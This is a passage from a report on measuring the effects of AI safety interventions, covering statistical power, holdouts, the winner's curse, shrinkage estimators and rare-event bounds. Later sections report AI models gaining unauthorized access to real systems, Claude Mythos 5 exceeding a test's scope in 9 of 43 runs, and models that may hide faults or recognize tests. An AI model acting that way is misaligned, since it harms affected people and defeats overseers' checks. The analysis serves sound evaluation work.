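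Comparing figures across these publications can be misleading. Williams and colleagues report 5.2 mental health violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, while the system card's 0.03% for GPT-5.5 is about 30 per 100,000, nearly six times as high. The harassment figure instead falls by 86%, from 63.4 for GPT-5.4 to a forecast of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these changes may be real, but differences in measurement probably explain much of them, and the published data are not enough to separate the two.

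Other results come from tests with difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the share of acceptable replies to prompts about violent illicit behavior rose from 91.3% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 95.9% after its May update and 96.7% after its June update. Transluce, an independent research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but sometimes handle less clear cases poorly, such as roleplay about suicide. Both tests compare models under similar conditions and so avoid drift in live traffic, but neither measures how often real users get a bad reply.

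OpenAI's transparency figures are counts without a denominator. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of the year. An increase in such counts could mean more harm, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for reporting. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for referrals and did not say how many users or conversations were behind them.

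In its October 30, 2026 announcement, OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with data on how well safeguards work. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has not said which metrics it will include. The new limits on violent content were due to start rolling out in November, so a single total for the half-year would mix about four months without them and less than two months with them. To show whether the limits worked, the report would need weekly rates from before and after the rollout, the number of conversations graded, and old conversations relabeled with the current grader. If some countries or groups of users got the limits earlier than others, the rollout dates for each would also allow a difference-in-differences analysis.

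## Pooling many small effects

A developer may launch dozens of safety measures in a year, each with an effect too small to detect, but their combined effect can still be large enough to measure. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski et al., 2026) reports that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search ranking over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by a total of 6%, although the average successful experiment added only 0.3%. Those figures imply that about 20 of the experiments succeeded.

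A developer can measure a combined effect directly with a holdout, a small, randomly chosen group of users who receive none of the new measures for several months. Drift affects the holdout and the other users equally because both use the product over the same period.

### Holdouts in industry

Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* describes the standard version. A small percentage of users receive none of the shipped changes, and the company compares them with everyone else instead of adding up the results of separate experiments. Eppo, which sells experimentation software, says Facebook replaces its holdout groups every six months.

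One reason to keep holdouts short is that old versions take work to maintain. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* explains that a team has to support two paths through the code for every feature it ships. If the old path breaks and nobody notices, the comparison is no longer reliable. A chatbot developer might have to keep an old model running just for the holdout.

Meta also uses holdouts to measure the effect of enforcing its content rules, but it selects posts instead of users. It leaves a small subset of violating posts in place for up to seven days before acting on them, which gives it a baseline for comparison.

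### Twenty measures that each prevent 1%

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose twenty interventions each remove 1% of the bad replies that the others leave. Together they leave 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, of the original bad replies, a reduction of 18.2%. The table uses GPT-5.4's rates and the formula 15.7/*r*² for independent events and equal arms.

| | One intervention | All twenty |
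|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 1% | 18.2% |
| Bad replies needed in the control arm | 157,000 | 470 |
| Graded turns per arm, self-harm | 4.2 billion | 13 million |
| Graded turns per arm, fabricated facts | 49 million | 150,000 |

The joint test needs about 330 times fewer events because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Averaging the results of twenty separate experiments would help much less, because it divides the variance by 20 but leaves the average effect at 1%. Each experiment would still need about 7,850 events per arm.

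The example assumes that the interventions don't overlap. If two filters block the same replies, the second adds nothing. If all twenty block the same 1%, the joint reduction is 1%.

Few developers would withhold twenty safeguards from half of their users. A smaller holdout takes more traffic:

| Share of users held out | Bad replies needed in the holdout | Total traffic compared with equal arms |
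|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 1 |
| 10% | 260 | 2.8 times |
| 5% | 250 | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 240 | 25 times |

The holdout needs about half as many events when the other arm is very large, because that arm contributes almost no noise. But a 1% holdout collects events slowly, and these figures assume that the developer grades all the traffic in both arms. If the developer instead grades equal numbers of turns from each arm, the grading for self-harm stays at 26 million turns. The holdout then needs all 470 events, and a 1% holdout takes 50 times as much traffic as equal arms. A long holdout also includes the same people for months, so repeated failures with a few users raise all these numbers by the design effect.

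### What the total cannot tell

A joint reduction of 18% does not show which interventions worked. If ten of them each reduced bad replies by 3% and the other ten each increased them by 1%, the holdout would show a reduction of 18.5%. The developer would have no reason to suspect the harmful ones, although removing them would increase the reduction to 26%.

Testing smaller batches recovers some of this information. Ten interventions that each prevent 1% of events jointly prevent 9.6%, which takes about 1,700 events per arm to detect. For example, the developer could withhold the filters from one group and the training changes from another to learn which contributes more. Each further split increases the number of events needed.

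### Why significant estimates are too large

The developer may instead look at the twenty experiments separately and keep the interventions with significant results. Gelman and Carlin's *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) explains why this is misleading when power is low. It calculates how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, and by what factor significant estimates exaggerate the true effect on average.

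Suppose each experiment grades 700,000 turns per arm for fabricated facts. The standard error of the relative change is then about 3 percentage points. An intervention that truly prevents 1% of fabrications has a 6% chance of producing a significant result. An estimate must be at least 5.8% in size to be significant, which is nearly six times the true effect. Significant estimates average about 7% in size, and 17% of them have the wrong sign, which makes the intervention appear harmful.

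The table shows how quickly the problem grows as power falls. The first row matches Gelman and Carlin's figures, and the others come from the same formulas.

| Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 0.01% |
| 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 10% | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 6% | 7 times | 17% |

An analyst has to estimate the likely true effect from evidence outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would be eight times too large on average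 and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

Kohavi and colleagues describe a published web design experiment with 919 visits, which found that rounded buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Their three replications, each with at least 1.9 million users, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. If the true effect had been 2%, the original experiment would have had a 3% chance of detecting it, and a significant estimate in the right direction would have been about 28 times too large on average.

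### Adding up the winners

The same selection inflates totals. A company that launches whatever looks good in tests and adds up the estimates will claim more than it achieved, an error known as the winner's curse. Suppose the developer launches each of the twenty interventions whose estimate shows any reduction, significant or not. On average, it launches 12.6 of them, with estimates that add up to about 35% and true effects that add up to 12.6%.

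Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this gap at Airbnb. As *MUSE* (2025) summarizes their work, they examined how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the total, and proposed estimators that correct for the bias. The size of the bias follows from the bell curve. If an intervention has true effect *δ* and standard error *s*, and the developer launches it when the estimate exceeds *c*, it adds on average

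*s* × *φ*((*c* − *δ*)/*s*)

to the error in the total, where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve. In the example *c* is zero, and each intervention adds about 1.1 percentage points, or 22 points for all twenty.

However, *δ* is unknown. If the developer uses each noisy estimate in its place, the correction removes on average only 73% of the bias here, and the corrected total is about 19% instead of 12.6%. A reader wrote to the statistician Andrew Gelman about Airbnb's post on the subject, doubting that its correction worked well. Gelman's reply, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, recommends modeling all the experiments together.

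A holdout avoids the winner's curse because the developer doesn't choose it for its result. It also accounts for other reasons the total effect can be smaller than expected. Eppo points out that some effects fade as the novelty wears off, and that changes can partly cancel each other out.

### Shrinking estimates toward the average

Modeling the experiments together means treating the true effects as draws from one distribution. A very large estimate is then more likely to be a modest effect with a lucky draw, so the analyst shrinks it toward the average. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula:

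shrunk estimate = (1 − *B*) × average effect + *B* × estimate, with *B* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects across experiments. Suppose interventions prevent 1% of bad replies on average, the standard error is 3 points, and one experiment shows a reduction of 7%. The result depends heavily on *τ*:

| Assumed spread of true effects, *τ* | Weight on the estimate, *B* | Shrunk estimate |
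|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3% | 1.2% |
| 1 point | 10% | 1.6% |
| 3 points | 50% | 4.0% |

If the assumed distribution is right, the shrunk estimates are correct on average, even for interventions the developer selected for their good results. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves this for the summed effect of launched features.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate *τ* from how much the results of past experiments vary beyond what their standard errors explain. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates *τ* and the individual effects together. Neither method can estimate *τ* precisely from a small number of experiments. If the true *τ* is 1 point, twenty experiments with standard errors of 3 points should produce estimates with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Chance can easily move that figure to 2.2 or 4.2, so the estimated *τ* could be anywhere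 from zero to nearly 3.

*Learning Across Experiments and Time* adds that real experiments often don't share one distribution. For example, a new self-harm filter and a reworded system prompt may have little in common. Coey and Cunningham's *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. The analyst randomly splits each past experiment into two smaller ones and learns to predict the result of one half from the other. Because the halves have separate chance errors, the prediction captures only the real part of the result. The method still requires many past experiments.

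### When a few effects are very large

The formula above assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, in which very large effects almost never occur. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a fat-tailed distribution, in which most effects are tiny and a few are very large. Experiments at Bing fit the fat-tailed distribution. The table uses the paper's figures for a typical Bing experiment with 20 million users, where the standard error is 0.0224%.

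| Observed improvement | Standard errors from zero | Shrunk estimate, bell curve | Shrunk estimate, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0.003% | 0 |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.021% | 0.010% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.031% | 0.050% |

When the distribution of true effects has fat tails, a barely significant result is probably luck, and pooling shrinks it by more than 80%. A result far outside the usual range is probably real and shrinks by less than half. An analyst who wrongly assumes a bell curve gives too much credit to mediocre changes and too little to the rare large success.

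Fat tails also affect how a developer should divide its traffic. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 1,466 Bing experiments and estimated that a test with 1 million users captures 75% of the value of one with 20 million, because even a small test detects the largest effects. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%. In the published version of this research, as quoted in the newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

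If safety interventions follow the same pattern, one or two of the twenty may account for most of the 18%, and small tests could find them. But Azevedo and colleagues warn that the results for Bing may not hold elsewhere. Two long-run measures at Bing also had thinner tails, and thinner tails make a few large experiments the better choice. Their model also leaves out effects on users during a test. That is reasonable for search rankings, but a safety change that backfires could do serious harm before the test ends.

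### The dispute over withholding safeguards

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful videos, but kept about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, on the old version. The Next Web, citing a confidential document, reports that this group included a 16-year-old who was shown suicide and self-harm content and later died. Two US senators called the decision to run the test "depraved" and demanded an explanation (Carville, 2026). The available facts do not show whether the new algorithm would have prevented the death.

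The senators object that TikTok did not disclose the test, that the group included minors, and that the company seemed mainly interested in how the safeguard affected engagement (letter quoted in Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*). According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the group's purpose was to measure how much the safeguard reduced daily active users. TikTok said that the test was routine and that it has since changed how it runs such tests.

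The argument for holdouts is that a company without one may keep ineffective or harmful measures for years. Meta says its holdouts show how enforcement reduces prevalence and where further investment would help most. The argument is weaker when a holdout withholds many measures at once, because a developer who doubts each measure may still be confident that together they protect people.

Pooling reduces the total harm that a test allows. With arms of equal size, the control group in the twenty-measure example has 470 bad replies, of which the measures would have prevented 86. Testing a single measure that prevents 1% of bad replies would take 157,000 bad replies in the control group, of which the measure would have prevented 1,570. But a holdout concentrates the risk on fewer people, who go for months without any of the protections.

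An internal TikTok report recommended shrinking the control group to below 1% of users, which would still have excluded at least 1.8 million people. Cutting a holdout from 10% to 1% only triples the smallest effect it can detect. If half of TikTok's 150 million US users were active on a given day, the smallest detectable change in that share would be about 0.04 percentage points with a 10% holdout and about 0.11 points with a 1% holdout. For common outcomes like this one, a much smaller group would have been precise enough for most purposes.

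Meta also limits the risk by ending each delay within seven days and never delaying enforcement against severe violations such as images of child exploitation. A developer could also keep minors or users who have shown signs of crisis out of the holdout, but the results would then not show how well the measures protect those groups. A short holdout also misses effects that build up over months.

A developer that rolls out safety measures gradually, to users in random order, doesn't need a separate holdout. To pool several measures this way, the developer has to launch them as a batch, so that the same users get all of them first. The comparison ends when the last group receives the batch, so this method works only for harms common enough to produce several hundred events by then.

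## When no feasible sample can settle the question

Testing several interventions together still requires a few hundred bad replies, and some harms never produce that many. Economists have had the same problem with advertising, where experiments on hundreds of thousands or millions of people often could not show whether an ad had paid for itself.

### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, so an estimate that the ads broke even is compatible with both a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

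An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. A 25% return therefore requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. But people spent $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. Putting these figures into the sample size rule gives the number of people needed for 80% power:

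| Question | Difference in sales per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Did ads with a 25% return have any effect? | 35 cents | 720,000 |
| Did they return 25% or only break even? | 7 cents | 18 million |
| Did they return 5% or only break even? | 1.4 cents | 450 million |

The sample size in the last row, for one arm alone, exceeds the population of the United States. Only three of the 25 experiments had enough power to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none had enough to distinguish a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

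The usual remedies helped only a little. Adjusting for earlier purchases removed at most 40% of the variance, and measuring for longer can even reduce the chance of detecting an effect. Lewis and Rao show that another week of data helps only if the ad's effect in that week is at least about half its average effect in the weeks before. The effect of the accuracy prompts on Facebook was likewise visible after an hour but not after three weeks.

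Comparisons without random assignment are much worse. If an ad costs half a cent per person and each new customer brings in $30 of profit, the ad breaks even when it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference is 600 times as large as the break-even effect.

Later experiments were cheaper and often had more statistical power. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes 432 experiments at Google that used "ghost ads". The system records when it would have shown the ad to someone in the control arm, so the advertiser does not have to buy placeholder ads for that arm. In *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of 1,673 advertising trials, 75% had at least a 50% chance of detecting a 10% rise in the outcome. For the same share of trials to have at least an 80% chance,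 the rise would have to be about 14%. These trials can often show that an ad had some effect, which is the easiest question in the table to answer.

### What carries over to safety

Retail sales had a standard deviation about ten times their mean. A yes-or-no event has that ratio when it occurs in 1% of cases. GPT-5.4's self-harm failures, which occur 3.7 times per 100,000 turns, have a standard deviation 164 times their mean, so they are far noisier than retail sales. The warning about comparisons without random assignment also applies here, because people who switch on a safety feature differ from people who don't.

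Safety interventions may have larger effects than ads. Because ads are cheap, a campaign can be profitable while having very little effect. A good filter may remove half of all bad replies or nearly all of them, and detecting an effect that large takes far fewer events.

Advertisers have a clear advantage over developers because shops record every sale anyway, while a developer has to pay for each graded turn and allow for the grader's mistakes. Advertisers can also make an effect easier to detect by spending more per person. Developers often can't strengthen an intervention this way, because many safety measures are either on or off.

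Showing that an intervention reduces harm by enough to justify its cost is harder than showing that it reduces harm at all. Advertising has the same problem. In the example, showing that an ad was profitable took 25 times as many people as showing that it had any effect.

### Turns, time and money

The table gives the number of graded turns needed per arm for 80% power. We calculated these numbers from the formula 15.7/(*r*²*p*), assuming independent turns and a perfect grader.

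| Base rate | 50% reduction | 10% reduction | 1% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63,000 | 1.6 million | 157 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 million | 157 million | 16 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 628 million | 16 billion | 1.6 trillion |

Whether these numbers are feasible depends on traffic and grading. Sharma and colleagues used a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day as an example. If a developer splits that traffic evenly between two arms and takes one turn from each conversation, each arm gets 50 million turns a day. Pinterest's system produces up to 100,000 labels a day, or 50,000 per arm.

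| Turns per arm | Time if traffic is the only limit | Time at 100,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | 2 minutes | 1 day |
| 1.6 million | 45 minutes | 1 month |
| 6.3 million | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 157 million | 3 days | 9 years |
| 628 million | 13 days | 34 years |
| 16 billion | 10 months | 860 years |
| 1.6 trillion | 86 years | 86,000 years |

A large chatbot therefore has enough traffic for every case except a 1% reduction in the rarest harm, but the cost of grading becomes a problem at much smaller sample sizes. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per turn, using a language model to grade 157 million turns per arm costs about $314,000 for both arms. The cost rises to $31 million for 16 billion turns per arm and $3.1 billion for 1.6 trillion.

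A simple first filter can reduce the amount of data that needs a full review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases where a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed only those. The same 52-fold reduction would cut 157 million turns to 3 million.

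Filtering works only if it catches nearly all the bad cases. Web addresses are easy to search for, but a reply that subtly encourages a delusion has no such marker. The search can also leave out relevant records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in August in transcripts the first scan had left out.

### Four limits

Different obstacles need different remedies:

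| Obstacle | What helps |
|---|---|
| Too few events exist | Testing several interventions together, if the harm is common enough |
| Grading costs too much | Weighted sampling, automated graders, triggered analysis |
| Bias is larger than the effect | Random assignment, blind human labels in both arms |
| The system changes before the data are in | More grading per day, sequential tests, holdouts |

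Money solves much of the grading problem, but only a better design reduces bias.

The fourth obstacle limits how long a developer can collect data. Suppose a model stays in use for 14 weeks, about the period that OpenAI's sample of GPT-5 conversations covers. At 100,000 labels a day, the developer can grade 4.9 million turns per arm. That is enough to detect a 6% reduction in a harm that occurs once in 1,000 turns, but a harm that occurs once in 100,000 turns would have to fall by about half to be detected. A holdout can keep the old model running for longer, but its users and the people attacking it will still change.

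Nothing eases the first obstacle when a harm has happened only a few times. Anthropic's wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Suppose half of the 481 million transcripts had come from models with a new safeguard, and all four incidents had occurred in the other half. The coin-toss method would give a *p*-value of 12.5%, so even a perfect safeguard would not have produced a significant result. The four incidents were also not independent, because all occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built.

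Weighted sampling cannot increase the number of events that occurred, and adjusting for earlier data does not remove the chance variation in a small count. Methods for very rare outputs can estimate how likely a model is to fail on a given prompt, but not how often people will write such prompts or what they will do with the answer.

### When nothing has happened yet

If a harm has never occurred in *N* independent cases, the data still put an upper limit on its rate. With a true rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no events is about *e*^(−*pN*). This falls to 5% when *pN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

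*p* ≤ 3/*N*.

(The two-sided intervals used earlier allow only a 2.5% error on each side, which gives 3.7/*N*.)

The bound is about 4 per million after 700,000 turns without an event, and about 6 per billion after 481 million. Even with the lower bound, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 230 such events a year. The bound is higher if the grader can miss events. A grader that catches half of them effectively halves *N* and doubles the bound.

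Even a very low upper bound on the rate of a catastrophe may be too high. To show with 95% confidence that one happens less than once in ten years, a developer would have to wait thirty years without one. Comparing two arms is even less informative, because if neither has an event, the result is compatible with any relative effect.

The formula also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and deliberate attackers break this assumption. Suppose one prompt in a billion defeats a filter. Ordinary users will almost never type it, but an attacker can search for it, use it a thousand times and publish it. The rate among ordinary users is a very poor guide to how long that search takes.

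A model that behaves differently later is a problem for the same reason. If it would misuse access to a company's servers but has never had that access, even a billion ordinary conversations don't test what it would do. The conversations also all come from one model, so if that model has a hidden fault that only a particular situation triggers, they count as a single case for that question, however many there are.

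### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

AI companies already have to assess risks of this kind without a measured rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment (goals or behavior that conflict with what the developer intended) on a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

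METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

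This doubt is about power. Finding no sign of misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have shown one. Suppose the reviewers start with a 10% probability that a model is severely misaligned. If the checks would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 8%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the checks never raise a false alarm.)

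Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more non-public data for a second review, about the risk from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The greater access gave METR better grounds for its conclusion, though it still relied on judgment.

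### Deciding without a measurable effect

A developer who can't measure the final effect can often measure the steps that lead to it. Suppose a filter is meant to block replies that give instructions for a weapon, which occur once in 10 million turns. Detecting a 90% reduction in live traffic would take more than 100 million graded turns per arm. But if the filter blocks 450 of 500 known examples, the developer knows that it catches 87% to 92% of replies like those. The developer can then test whether people who get blocked succeed by rewording the request. The developer still won't know whether real cases will resemble the examples.

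Stress tests deliberately create dangerous situations so that failures become common enough to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

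That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. A developer could detect a halving of this rate with about 190 runs of each version. But the rate comes from one exercise, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. It shows that the failure can happen and gives the developer something to improve, but it does not measure how often the failure will happen in ordinary use.

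Developers can sometimes use bounds on a filter's effect to decide whether to deploy it, without estimating the effect itself. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million turns a day and one in 10 million is bad, which is about ten a day. Suppose also that the filter would block 0.05% of harmless requests, or 50,000 a day. Even if it prevented every bad turn, it would block 5,000 harmless requests for each one prevented. A developer who thinks that is too many can reject the filter without an experiment. If the bad turns could help someone cause mass deaths, blocking 50,000 harmless requests a day may be acceptable even if the filter stops only some of the bad turns.

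Whether a test is worth its cost depends on whether the result could change the decision. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year, and the developer thinks it equally likely that the filter prevents $4 million of harm a year or does nothing. The expected benefit is $2 million a year, so on present evidence the developer should launch it. A perfect test would save the $1 million in the half of cases where the filter does nothing, so a test is worth at most $500,000 per year of use. Grading that costs $314,000 might be justified, but grading that costs $31 million is not. A test too small to change the developer's mind has no value for this decision, even if it is cheap.

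Better measurement is not always worth paying for, even where it is possible. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) applies similar reasoning to companies that choose among many projects. In its e-commerce example, a given reduction in noise reliably led to better choices. In a marketing example based on 184 campaigns, the same reduction was not enough to make investing in better measurement safe, because the campaigns' true effects varied more and the company could carry out fewer of them.

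### Can this excuse useless measures?

A developer could use all of this to defend a measure that does nothing. Unproven spending can last a long time, as it has in advertising. *Why Do Firms Buy Ads?*, a blog post about Lewis and Rao's work, concludes that firms almost never have enough data to justify their belief that ads work. Lewis and Rao found that similar companies spend very different amounts. For example, the online broker ETrade spent 12.6% of its revenue on advertising, while its competitor TD Ameritrade spent about 1.8%. Lewis and Rao do not consider this conclusive, but they would expect such differences if firms rarely learn whether their ads pay.

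They also point out that an employee who buys ads and gets a bonus when the ads seem to work has a reason to report good results and leave out bad ones. A safety team has a similar reason to praise its own filters, and a company can show regulators a long list of safeguards that nobody has tested. These measures also cause refused requests and delays for users.

If developers required a measured effect for every intervention, they would protect people only against common harms. But they can still require evidence from a test that the intervention could have failed. Lewis and Rao cite a study by eBay's own researchers. In a very large experiment on search ads that did not mention eBay's name, the estimated return was a loss of 68%, but the interval extended to a profit of 16%. The researchers also paused ads that did mention eBay and tracked where people clicked. Most people who would have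 clicked on an ad clicked on the free link to eBay instead. This test of the mechanism showed that most of the paid clicks brought eBay no additional visits.

If a filter blocks only replies that the model's own training already prevents, switching it off in a stress test will change nothing, and the developer can remove it. The developer can also remove a safety measure that exceeds a limit on wrongful refusals set before launch. Giving a measure an expiry date also helps, since the team then has to defend it again with newer tests.

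These rules work less well for harms that nobody has observed, because researchers have to invent the test cases. A safeguard can pass all of them and still miss the real danger. That evidence may be enough to justify a safeguard with few side effects, but one that blocks many harmless requests needs a stronger argument that the danger is real and that the safeguard would stop it.
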